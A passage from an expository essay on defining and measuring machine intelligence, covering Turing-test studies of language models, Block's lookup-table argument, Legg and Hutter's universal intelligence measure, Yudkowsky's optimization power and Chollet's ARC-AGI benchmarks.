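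The test is therefore only half of an operational definition. It settles the question for systems that pass and leaves it open for those that fail, such as a chess program or a dog. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described what follows if the definition is completed by saying that a system is intelligent if, and only if, it passes. The test becomes infallible by decree, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether an intelligent machine failed because it had blown a fuse. Turing may not have wanted a definition. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but that it was near enough for the purpose.

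### Systems that have passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version of the test with 126 students at their university in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was human. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games. A system passed unless interrogators judged it to be the human significantly less than half the time.

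Some of the language models got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with background information such as recent news. Others also got the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly answers in fewer than five words, and doesn't know much about the world.

| System | Picked as human in student games (%) | Picked as human in Prolific games (%) | Overall (%) |
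|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that works by spotting keywords. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the interrogators were not guessing, since guessers would have picked it as the human half the time.

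Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of games, which is more than the test requires. If they had been unable to tell the model from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. They did detect a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, evidently because the model's persona matched their idea of a human being better than the real people did. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the human in 73 per cent of games.

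In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, most of the verdicts had little to do with intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something an AI would know. An AI can therefore do better by seeming to know less, which would be a serious fault in an intelligence test. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

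Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail the test in Finnish, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs a good deal from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that the human players received and had it write its own role prompt. The 36 judges could take as long as they liked, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

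The result is weaker than it looks because, with so few games, the figures are also compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. If a pass means finding no significant difference from chance, using fewer judges makes the test easier for any machine to pass. This objection applies much less to the 2025 experiment, because GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance.

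The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a respondent was human, and verdicts based on such cues were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community. Sociologists have used the same game for two decades to study groups of people. In one study, second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. This difficulty doesn't suggest that they lack intelligence, which illustrates why Turing did not make passing a necessary condition for intelligence.

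### Block's machine

Block thought that a definition of intelligence should not depend on how gullible interrogators are. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA found the word "father", which ranked above "everybody" in its list, and printed a stock question about fathers. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge might also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style.

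So Block removed the judge and made the behavioural view as strong as he could, defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Because the definition says "any", a system can't qualify just because the interrogator failed to think of a hard question. The word "capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or playing dumb but could reply sensibly under other conditions. Block granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

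Block then described a machine that meets this definition. A large team of programmers writes down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. Each time the interrogator types again, the machine picks a conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would answer sensibly for an hour, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers who wrote them.

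Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word in a conversation can be any of 10⁴, so the number of possible strings of 500 words is

(10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 500 words. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁹⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, a machine that stored them all would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine would need fewer entries if it stored a single reply to each thing the interrogator might have typed so far. If the interrogator types half of the 500 words, that still leaves up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, and the interrogator's first 20 words alone allow 10⁸⁰. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation made only of meaningful sentences.

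One reply to Block is that a machine that nobody could build doesn't count against a practical test. Shopkeepers check banknotes under ultraviolet light although a perfect forgery is logically possible, and they are right to do so as long as nobody can make one. Similarly, an examiner has to rule out only the unintelligent systems that somebody could build.

Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If "intelligent" just means having the capacity for sensible replies, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity should be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. His machine is not a contradiction, so "intelligent" must mean something else, even if the machine is physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly distinguishes the test itself from the view, also called by that name, that certain behaviour is logically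 sufficient for having a mind. Block's argument is about that view.

He also denied that he was giving the word "intelligence" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each one's moves onto the other board, so they are really playing each other. We would think Jones was a genius until we found out. Our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead us when it only repeats someone else's thinking.

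Because the table is unmanageably large, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed calling a system intelligent only if it gives sensible replies without letting the amount of search explode. Block replied that this concedes his point, because how much a system searches is a fact about its internal workings. He also doubted that the proposal would work, since human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation.

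*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour might show this after the hour is up, when the stored conversations run out. Block had considered tests of unlimited length and answered that people would fail them too, because they die. But he admitted that he was not sure what he would say about human intelligence if he learned that human brains work by looking up stored replies.

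Block's argument counts against a purely behavioural definition for anyone who agrees that his machine is not intelligent. It is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Because the full table is impossible to build, a system that copes with a long and unpredictable conversation must be producing its replies in some more compact way. That does not settle whether the system is intelligent, but anyone who cites Block against a language model has to show that the model resembles his table in the relevant respect.

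### A short program and an IQ test

An unintelligent program can do well on narrower tests. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe reported a short program that scored near the human average on several IQ tests. Such tests use a limited number of question types. To continue the series 3, 7, 11, 15, a program can subtract each number from the next, find that the difference is always 4, and print 19. If the differences vary, it can try ratios. These methods would not help it follow an argument or plan a trip.

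In people, a high score on such a test predicts ability at other tasks. The program's score, like a pocket calculator's, is an accurate count of the questions it answered, but it predicts nothing beyond the test.

Professional exams have the same weakness. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, complains that when a language model passes a medical licensing exam, people report that it has shown medical reasoning. The exam samples knowledge that a human candidate has connected to much else through years of training, but somebody has to check separately whether a model has those connections. A present-day model can do vastly more than the 2003 program and may well have them, but the exam score alone doesn't establish that it does.

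The Finnish judges relied on a cue that had stopped being valid in this way. A missing comma was decent evidence of a human author while programs wrote tidy prose, but not once a program could leave commas out.

### The 2026 dispute

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues look for breadth across many fields and depth within them. According to Johnson, they consider several other demands irrelevant. General intelligence does not require perfection, since people have false memories and biases. It does not require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. It also does not require mastery of every task, since no individual has that.

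In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) first objects to the definition Chen and colleagues start from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. He argues that this is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow as well. In Feser's view, a behavioural definition likewise covers both real intelligence and a good simulation of it. He thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and that skill at mathematics or language results from these abilities.

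The charge of circularity has some merit, but a list of tasks with a scoring rule would answer it. The comparison with gold helps Feser less than it seems, because a better test usually catches a fake that a crude one lets through. Miners can tell gold from pyrite by its density, which is nearly four times as high. Feser would not accept that this applies to intelligence. He compares AI to stage magic, which remains a trick however convincing it is, because the magician uses ordinary methods. He says that programs respond to the physical form of words, not their meaning, and that further training only improves the simulation.

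That argument depends on knowing that the methods can't produce the real thing. We know this about a conjuror's methods because we know what sleight of hand can do. But Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, says of language models that researchers "do not understand why we were successful". A reader commenting on Feser's post asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers. A tester could look for such a behaviour if it exists. If none does, Feser and his opponents could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether computers are intelligent, and no operational definition could settle their disagreement.

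Konigsberg takes a position between these two. He compares AI evaluation to psychology between 1913, when John Watson declared that psychologists should study only observable behaviour, and the late 1950s, when psychologists returned to investigating what happens between stimulus and response. He argues that testers who look only at outputs can't distinguish a system that reasons its way to an answer from one that retrieves it. He rejects Turing's reply that we judge other people by their behaviour too, because when someone says they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a childhood like ours. We have no such background knowledge about a machine.

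Cognitive psychologists never gave up studying behaviour, but researchers such as Newell and Simon began using it to decide between theories of the underlying process. Konigsberg, too, calls behavioural evidence indispensable. With machines, researchers can also alter the process directly, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts into a model's activations. But they still need some account of which processes count as intelligent. Block could say only that his machine's processing lacked "richness", and admitted he wished he could say more.

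### Moving the bar

People who think machines are already intelligent often complain that once a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, critics say the task never required it. Jones and Bergen suggest how critics can do this in good faith. Computers came to excel at logic and arithmetic, so people stopped treating these as distinctively human and looked for signs of social intelligence instead.

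Changing a standard is reasonable when somebody learns that people or machines can meet it without having the quality it was meant to detect. Anyone who stops admiring Jones after discovering how he played the grandmasters is not being unfair to him, because they would judge any other player, human or machine, the same way. Block also published his objection to the Turing test more than forty years before GPT-4.5 passed, so he can't have devised the objection to exclude that model.

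Raising the standard to a level that most people would fail is much less reasonable. Johnson says that Chen and colleagues think industry leaders do this when they ask for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which matter for profit but which we don't demand of a person before calling them intelligent. A critic who insists on them should either accept that most people lack general intelligence too or say that the demand concerns something else. Vannacci's condition may be one that no observation could satisfy, in which case it isn't a higher standard.

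People can also relax a standard. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus accuses Chen and colleagues of reaching their conclusion by redefining what AGI has historically meant, and of confusing performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole. The accusation is hard to assess because the term never had one agreed meaning, but anyone who relaxes a standard, like anyone who raises one, should give a reason that does not depend on which systems would then meet it.

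A pass mark is harder to change unnoticed if it is registered before the experiment. Segersven and Henttonen registered theirs, predicted that the model would fail, and reported that it had passed. They then argued that the test measures membership of a community rather than intelligence. Sociologists had used the test this way, with only people taking part, long before a language model could do so, so the argument wasn't simply a change of standard after the model passed.

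## How do the mathematical definitions work?

The result of Turing's test depends partly on the interrogator. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) removes the interrogator by counting every task a computer could set. It turns Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, about achieving goals in many environments, into a formula that gives each agent a number. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a formula that starts from the result an agent achieves.

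### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be any rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far, so it could be a program or a person pressing keys.

The reward replaces instructions, because Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that a machine understands language. Researchers test animals the same way. They can't explain a task to a rat, but a rat that gets food after the right response can work out what to do. A known drawback of this method is that a low score can mean either that the animal couldn't do the task or that it never discovered what the task was.

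In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 is the better guess, but the agent can find this out only by keeping count of the results.

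*V* is the total reward an agent can expect from an environment, averaged over any randomness. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose a cautious agent quickly finds an action worth 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it, while a curious one explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the cautious agent has 90 and the curious one 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and from then on the curious agent leads.

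Engineers usually settle this by discounting, which means shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. At a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away keeps less than 1 per cent of its value. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a factor that somebody has to pick, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Such an environment can't give the same positive reward forever, so its own reward schedule determines how much speed matters.

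### Weighting environments by simplicity

The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps to this limit. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the expression 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives 58 when *k* is 5. Testers mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

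The simplest explanation can be wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. You get the note if you say yes. After a dozen rounds any sensible person would keep saying yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim person who has noticed no pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want to reward choices that were likely to succeed given what the agent knew, so they average over many environments.

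The mathematical definitions measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low *K* because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits usually have a high *K* because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. The program runs on a fixed computer, called the reference machine, which we can think of as a programming language.

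An environment's weight is 2 to the power −*K*, so every extra bit halves it. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 5-bit program, for instance, has a weight of 1/32. (No complete program may be the beginning of another one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

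where the sum runs over all the environments μ. In words, we take the reward that the agent can expect in each environment, multiply it by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

The weights reflect how complex an environment is, not how hard it is to do well in. An extremely complex environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter argued that the formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores badly. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that has little weight in the formula. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue.

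That learner still fails in an environment that rewards an action only when it differs from the previous one, because it doesn't remember what it did last. An agent with a longer memory succeeds there but may fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom of the slide gives a small reward, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for the same two cycles, so an agent that plans two steps ahead will climb.

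AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, weights each one by 2 to the power −*K*, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which no computer can do. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but they thought we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

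### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with description lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Length (bits) | Weight | *V* for agent A | *V* for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256, and agent B scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028 = 0.241. A is more intelligent by this measure because it does well in the simplest environment, although B does better in the other two.

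Now suppose we use another reference machine, on which environment 1 takes 3 bits to describe and environment 2 takes 2. A's score falls to 0.169 and B's rises to 0.303. B is now well ahead, although each agent earns the same reward in each environment as before.

Real programming languages differ in which environments they can describe with short programs. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a language built around lists gives short programs to environments made of lists, while one built around logical rules favours environments with a logical structure. Someone who wanted a high score would design the agent to suit the language.

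Any such machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than the translator's length. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless for this reason, and a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. But in the formula for universal intelligence *K* is an exponent, so ten extra bits make a weight 1,024 times smaller.

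### Badly chosen reference machines

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the order of agents can change much more drastically than in the example. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If they choose AIXI's first action as the one that leads to hell, AIXI scores below 0.001.

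They also prove that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum on the original measure if someone builds it around a badly chosen machine.

This happens because such an AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some routine leads to hell. It therefore keeps to the routine as long as the routine earns reasonably high rewards, and never finds out that it was wrong. If the routine predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will keep getting a third of the digits right, though it could get about half right by guessing at random.

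Pure prediction does not have this problem. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes when a program of this type predicts a computable sequence. A forecaster who wrongly predicts rain still sees whether it rains, but an agent that never leaves a room never sees evidence that could correct its beliefs about the corridor.

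These machines are contrived, so one reply is to allow only natural ones. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure needs some such restriction to be unbiased, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines with short translators to and from a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Requiring a short translator is also weak protection, because Leike and Hutter can make AIXI follow a routine whenever it expects more than 0.001 from it, using a machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

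Without weights, the definition could not rank agents. For every agent, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any agent that acts differently. So no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. Anyone who agrees still has to choose other weights and defend them.

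In 2007 Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the merits of their measure, though they admitted that its ranking of agents could change with the choice of reference machine. By 2015 Hutter and Leike were calling it "entirely subjective". That description is fair if any reference machine is allowed. Researchers who agree on one will all get the same ranking, but the ranking will still depend on their choice.

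### From the formula to a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute *K* in general. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through all strings of digits, finds the first with a *K* of more than a million bits, and prints it. But this program would be a description of that string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's *K*.

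Finding the shortest program for an environment is difficult in practice because some programs never stop. We would have to run all the shorter candidates, and no general method can tell whether one that is still running will ever finish. We can show that a description is short by producing it, but we usually can't show that it is the shortest.

Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many. If we defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather define intelligence cleanly and keep improving the tests.

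This is a good defence of the formula as an ideal, but it means universal intelligence is not an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, because no examiner can carry out the procedure. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) takes four standards for a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He treats testability as a sign of fruitfulness. By these standards, the formula does very well on exactness, but testing requires a substitute for it.

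Legg and Veness built such a substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generate random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and use each program as an environment, which avoids calculating *K*. Long programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling itself applies the weights. In each cycle the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. It runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores about zero. The agent's score is its average reward.

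Legg and Veness tried the test on six kinds of agent, using 10,000 sampled programs for most of them. The agents were the random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action in each situation, and a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles the scores rose in that order, as they had expected. In shorter trials the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. The ranking therefore depends partly on the trial's length, as it did for the cautious and curious agents.

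The test leaves out environments that need long computations. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five did not make interesting environments. They used only one reference machine. Small variations to it, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, made little difference, which is encouraging, but an unrelated language might still give different results. The main evidence that the test works is that it ranked agents as its designers expected.

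An older test, the C-test of 1998, uses a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. The examinee continues series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14, and the next letter is d. People have taken this test with plausible results, but it only tests pattern-spotting, so it can't show how well they explore. Preparing it also takes a lot of computation, since finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

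Researchers have also given people tests in which they must act. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compares people with AI algorithms, and cites Sanghi and Dowe's short program as evidence that IQ tests do not measure machine intelligence. Legg and Veness describe one experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in environments with only three, six or nine randomly connected states. They suspected that the environments were at fault, because random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but they offered no separate evidence for this. Rejecting a test because people do badly on it still makes human performance the standard for intelligence.

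### Optimization power

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures how unlikely a result would be if nothing had steered towards it. He starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost any other arrangement of those atoms would not be a vehicle, and most of those that could drive would be worse than the Corolla. Although better cars are possible, whoever designed the Corolla had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

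To measure optimization power, we list the possible outcomes, rank them from best to worst, and count those that are at least as good as the one achieved. If there are *N* outcomes and *n* of them are at least as good, the optimization power in bits is

log₂(*N* / *n*)

Suppose a gardener has ten plants and can put each one in sun or shade, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. If we rank them by how well the plants flower, and 4 arrangements, including hers, are at least as good as the one she chose, that is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256. Her choice gets 8 bits, because 256 = 2⁸. If we rank the same arrangements by how easy they are to water, and 512 are at least as good as hers, that is 1 in 2, so her choice gets 1 bit.

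A gardener who tossed a coin for each plant would average about 1.4 bits under either ranking, if there were no ties, so one bit is no sign of skill. Even 8 bits could be luck, since the coin-tosser would do that well once in 256 attempts. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by using expected reward. Yudkowsky suggests that an observer could judge plans by their likely results, but notes that an observer who knows less than the planner will underestimate the planner.

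The score also depends on what we count as possible. Suppose each pot could also be placed upside down, which would kill the plant. There are now 2²⁰ arrangements, about a million, and still only 4 as good as the gardener's, so she gets 18 bits. The extra 10 bits are for not turning any pots over. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, objected that the measure seemed to reflect the size of the problem more than anything else.

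*How to measure optimisation power* similarly asks what it means to say that a result would take a million random tries. A random try could mean shuffling the Corolla's atoms or shuffling the parts of its air conditioner. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice explicit by starting from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing in particular. If the nursery's delivery van left the plants in one of the four best arrangements half the time, the gardener's 8 bits would fall to 1. Someone has to choose the default, as with Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

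### From optimization to intelligence

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power, because a system can get a good result by brute force. In the comments on *Optimization*, a reader pointed out that if effort doesn't count, the best method is usually to try everything. Someone who picks arrangements of the ten plants at random needs about 256 tries, on average, to find one of the top four. Each additional bit of optimization power doubles the average number of tries.

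Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used, and calls intelligence "efficient optimization". Natural selection made the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it took an enormous number of generations. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers achieve their results with far less time and material.

He also requires breadth. Deep Blue steers chess games very effectively but can't steer anything else, whereas people use the same brain for farming, law and engineering. *What is Intelligence?*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, uses his phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" as its working definition. MIRI calls this imprecise and suggests that a more exact version would average over a standard set of preferences and environments, with more weight on those that matter to us, such as doing science rather than painting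 abstract art. This brings back the problem of choosing weights, though MIRI says openly that human interests would decide them.

Dividing by resources creates two problems. Time, energy and memory have no common unit, so whether a fast system that uses a lot of power ranks above a slow one that uses little may depend on how time is weighed against energy. Guessing also scores too well under the simple ratio. An arrangement chosen by coin tosses scores about 1.4 bits for a single try, while finding one of the best four by random search scores 8 bits for about 256 tries, or 0.03 bits per try. It makes more sense to compare the resources that different systems need for the same result.

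Legg and Hutter think that efficiency should not be part of the definition at all. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a person because its brain is smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from its observations, since a slow learner misses rewards, but not how much computing it does. (Chollet's measure makes the speed of learning central.)

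The two sides therefore treat Block's conversation machine in opposite ways. Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table could be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, however large it is. By Yudkowsky's definition it would have almost no intelligence, because it needs so much memory. This agrees better with Block's intuition, but the definition is no longer purely behavioural, because an examiner would have to look inside the machine or at least measure how much electricity it uses.

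### Rewards and rankings from outside

Neither definition uses introspection or self-estimates, or requires a system to resemble a person. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky dismisses the dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection as "mere black boxes containing human parts". His own measure applies even to natural selection, which has no desires. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he came to think of optimization as a physical process that squeezes the future into a narrow region, because the word "goal" makes people imagine someone who wants something.

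Neither formula gives a number until someone supplies the reward or the ranking. Legg and Hutter let the environment issue the rewards, which works for a game or a laboratory test. They concede that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. When a person touches something hot, for example, the pain comes from the person's own body. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward constantly, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would contain a separate goal system that issues rewards based on the state of the world.

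The choice of goal can determine what counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the goal were to have as many descendants as possible. The gardener's arrangement is worth 8 bits if she wanted flowers and 1 bit if she wanted easy watering. An examiner who doesn't know which she wanted has to find out, or infer it from what she does, before counting.

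## Do current tests of general intelligence in AI agree?

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, and nobody can measure optimization power without first ranking the possible outcomes. People who evaluate today's AI systems have therefore chosen their own tasks and scoring rules. Most of their working definitions rely on one of four measures: how efficiently a system learns, how its abilities compare with a person's, how much its work is worth, or how long a task it can finish.

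### Skill that engineers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because engineers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. With enough of either, a program can play superb chess and still be unable to play draughts. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill comes from the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

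His own definition is about how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out its weights and averages, the formula gives a system that masters a task a credit of

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when what worked during practice does not work in the test. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 master a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.8. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 0.7, their credits are 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2 and 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

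Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold priors and experience constant instead of calculating them. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules require only "core knowledge", for example that objects persist or that one shape can lie inside another. Every task is different, and the official test tasks are secret.

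Even so, entrants used computing power and human programming to get some of the skill. The winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In March 2025 the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. A typical task took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version, and the best entry in that year's contest solved 24 per cent. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second.

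### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is so easy that random play sometimes completes it. To keep the games different, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs.

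The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a player who needs twice the baseline gets 25 per cent of the credit. That fits the rule

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the player's number of actions. Someone who needs ten times the baseline gets 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. The score therefore penalizes a system for trying many things out but not for computing a great deal, which is the choice that Legg and Hutter made and Yudkowsky rejected.

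The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that people have solved every game, but an ordinary person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The test also measures less than Chollet's definition requires. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, but the action count covers only experience within the game. The designers tried to make priors equal by using only core knowledge, but a language model may have practised on a huge number of similar games during training, and its action count would not show this. A person also sees each frame as a picture, while the model gets it as 4,096 numbers in text. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception,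 but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* has the subtitle "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

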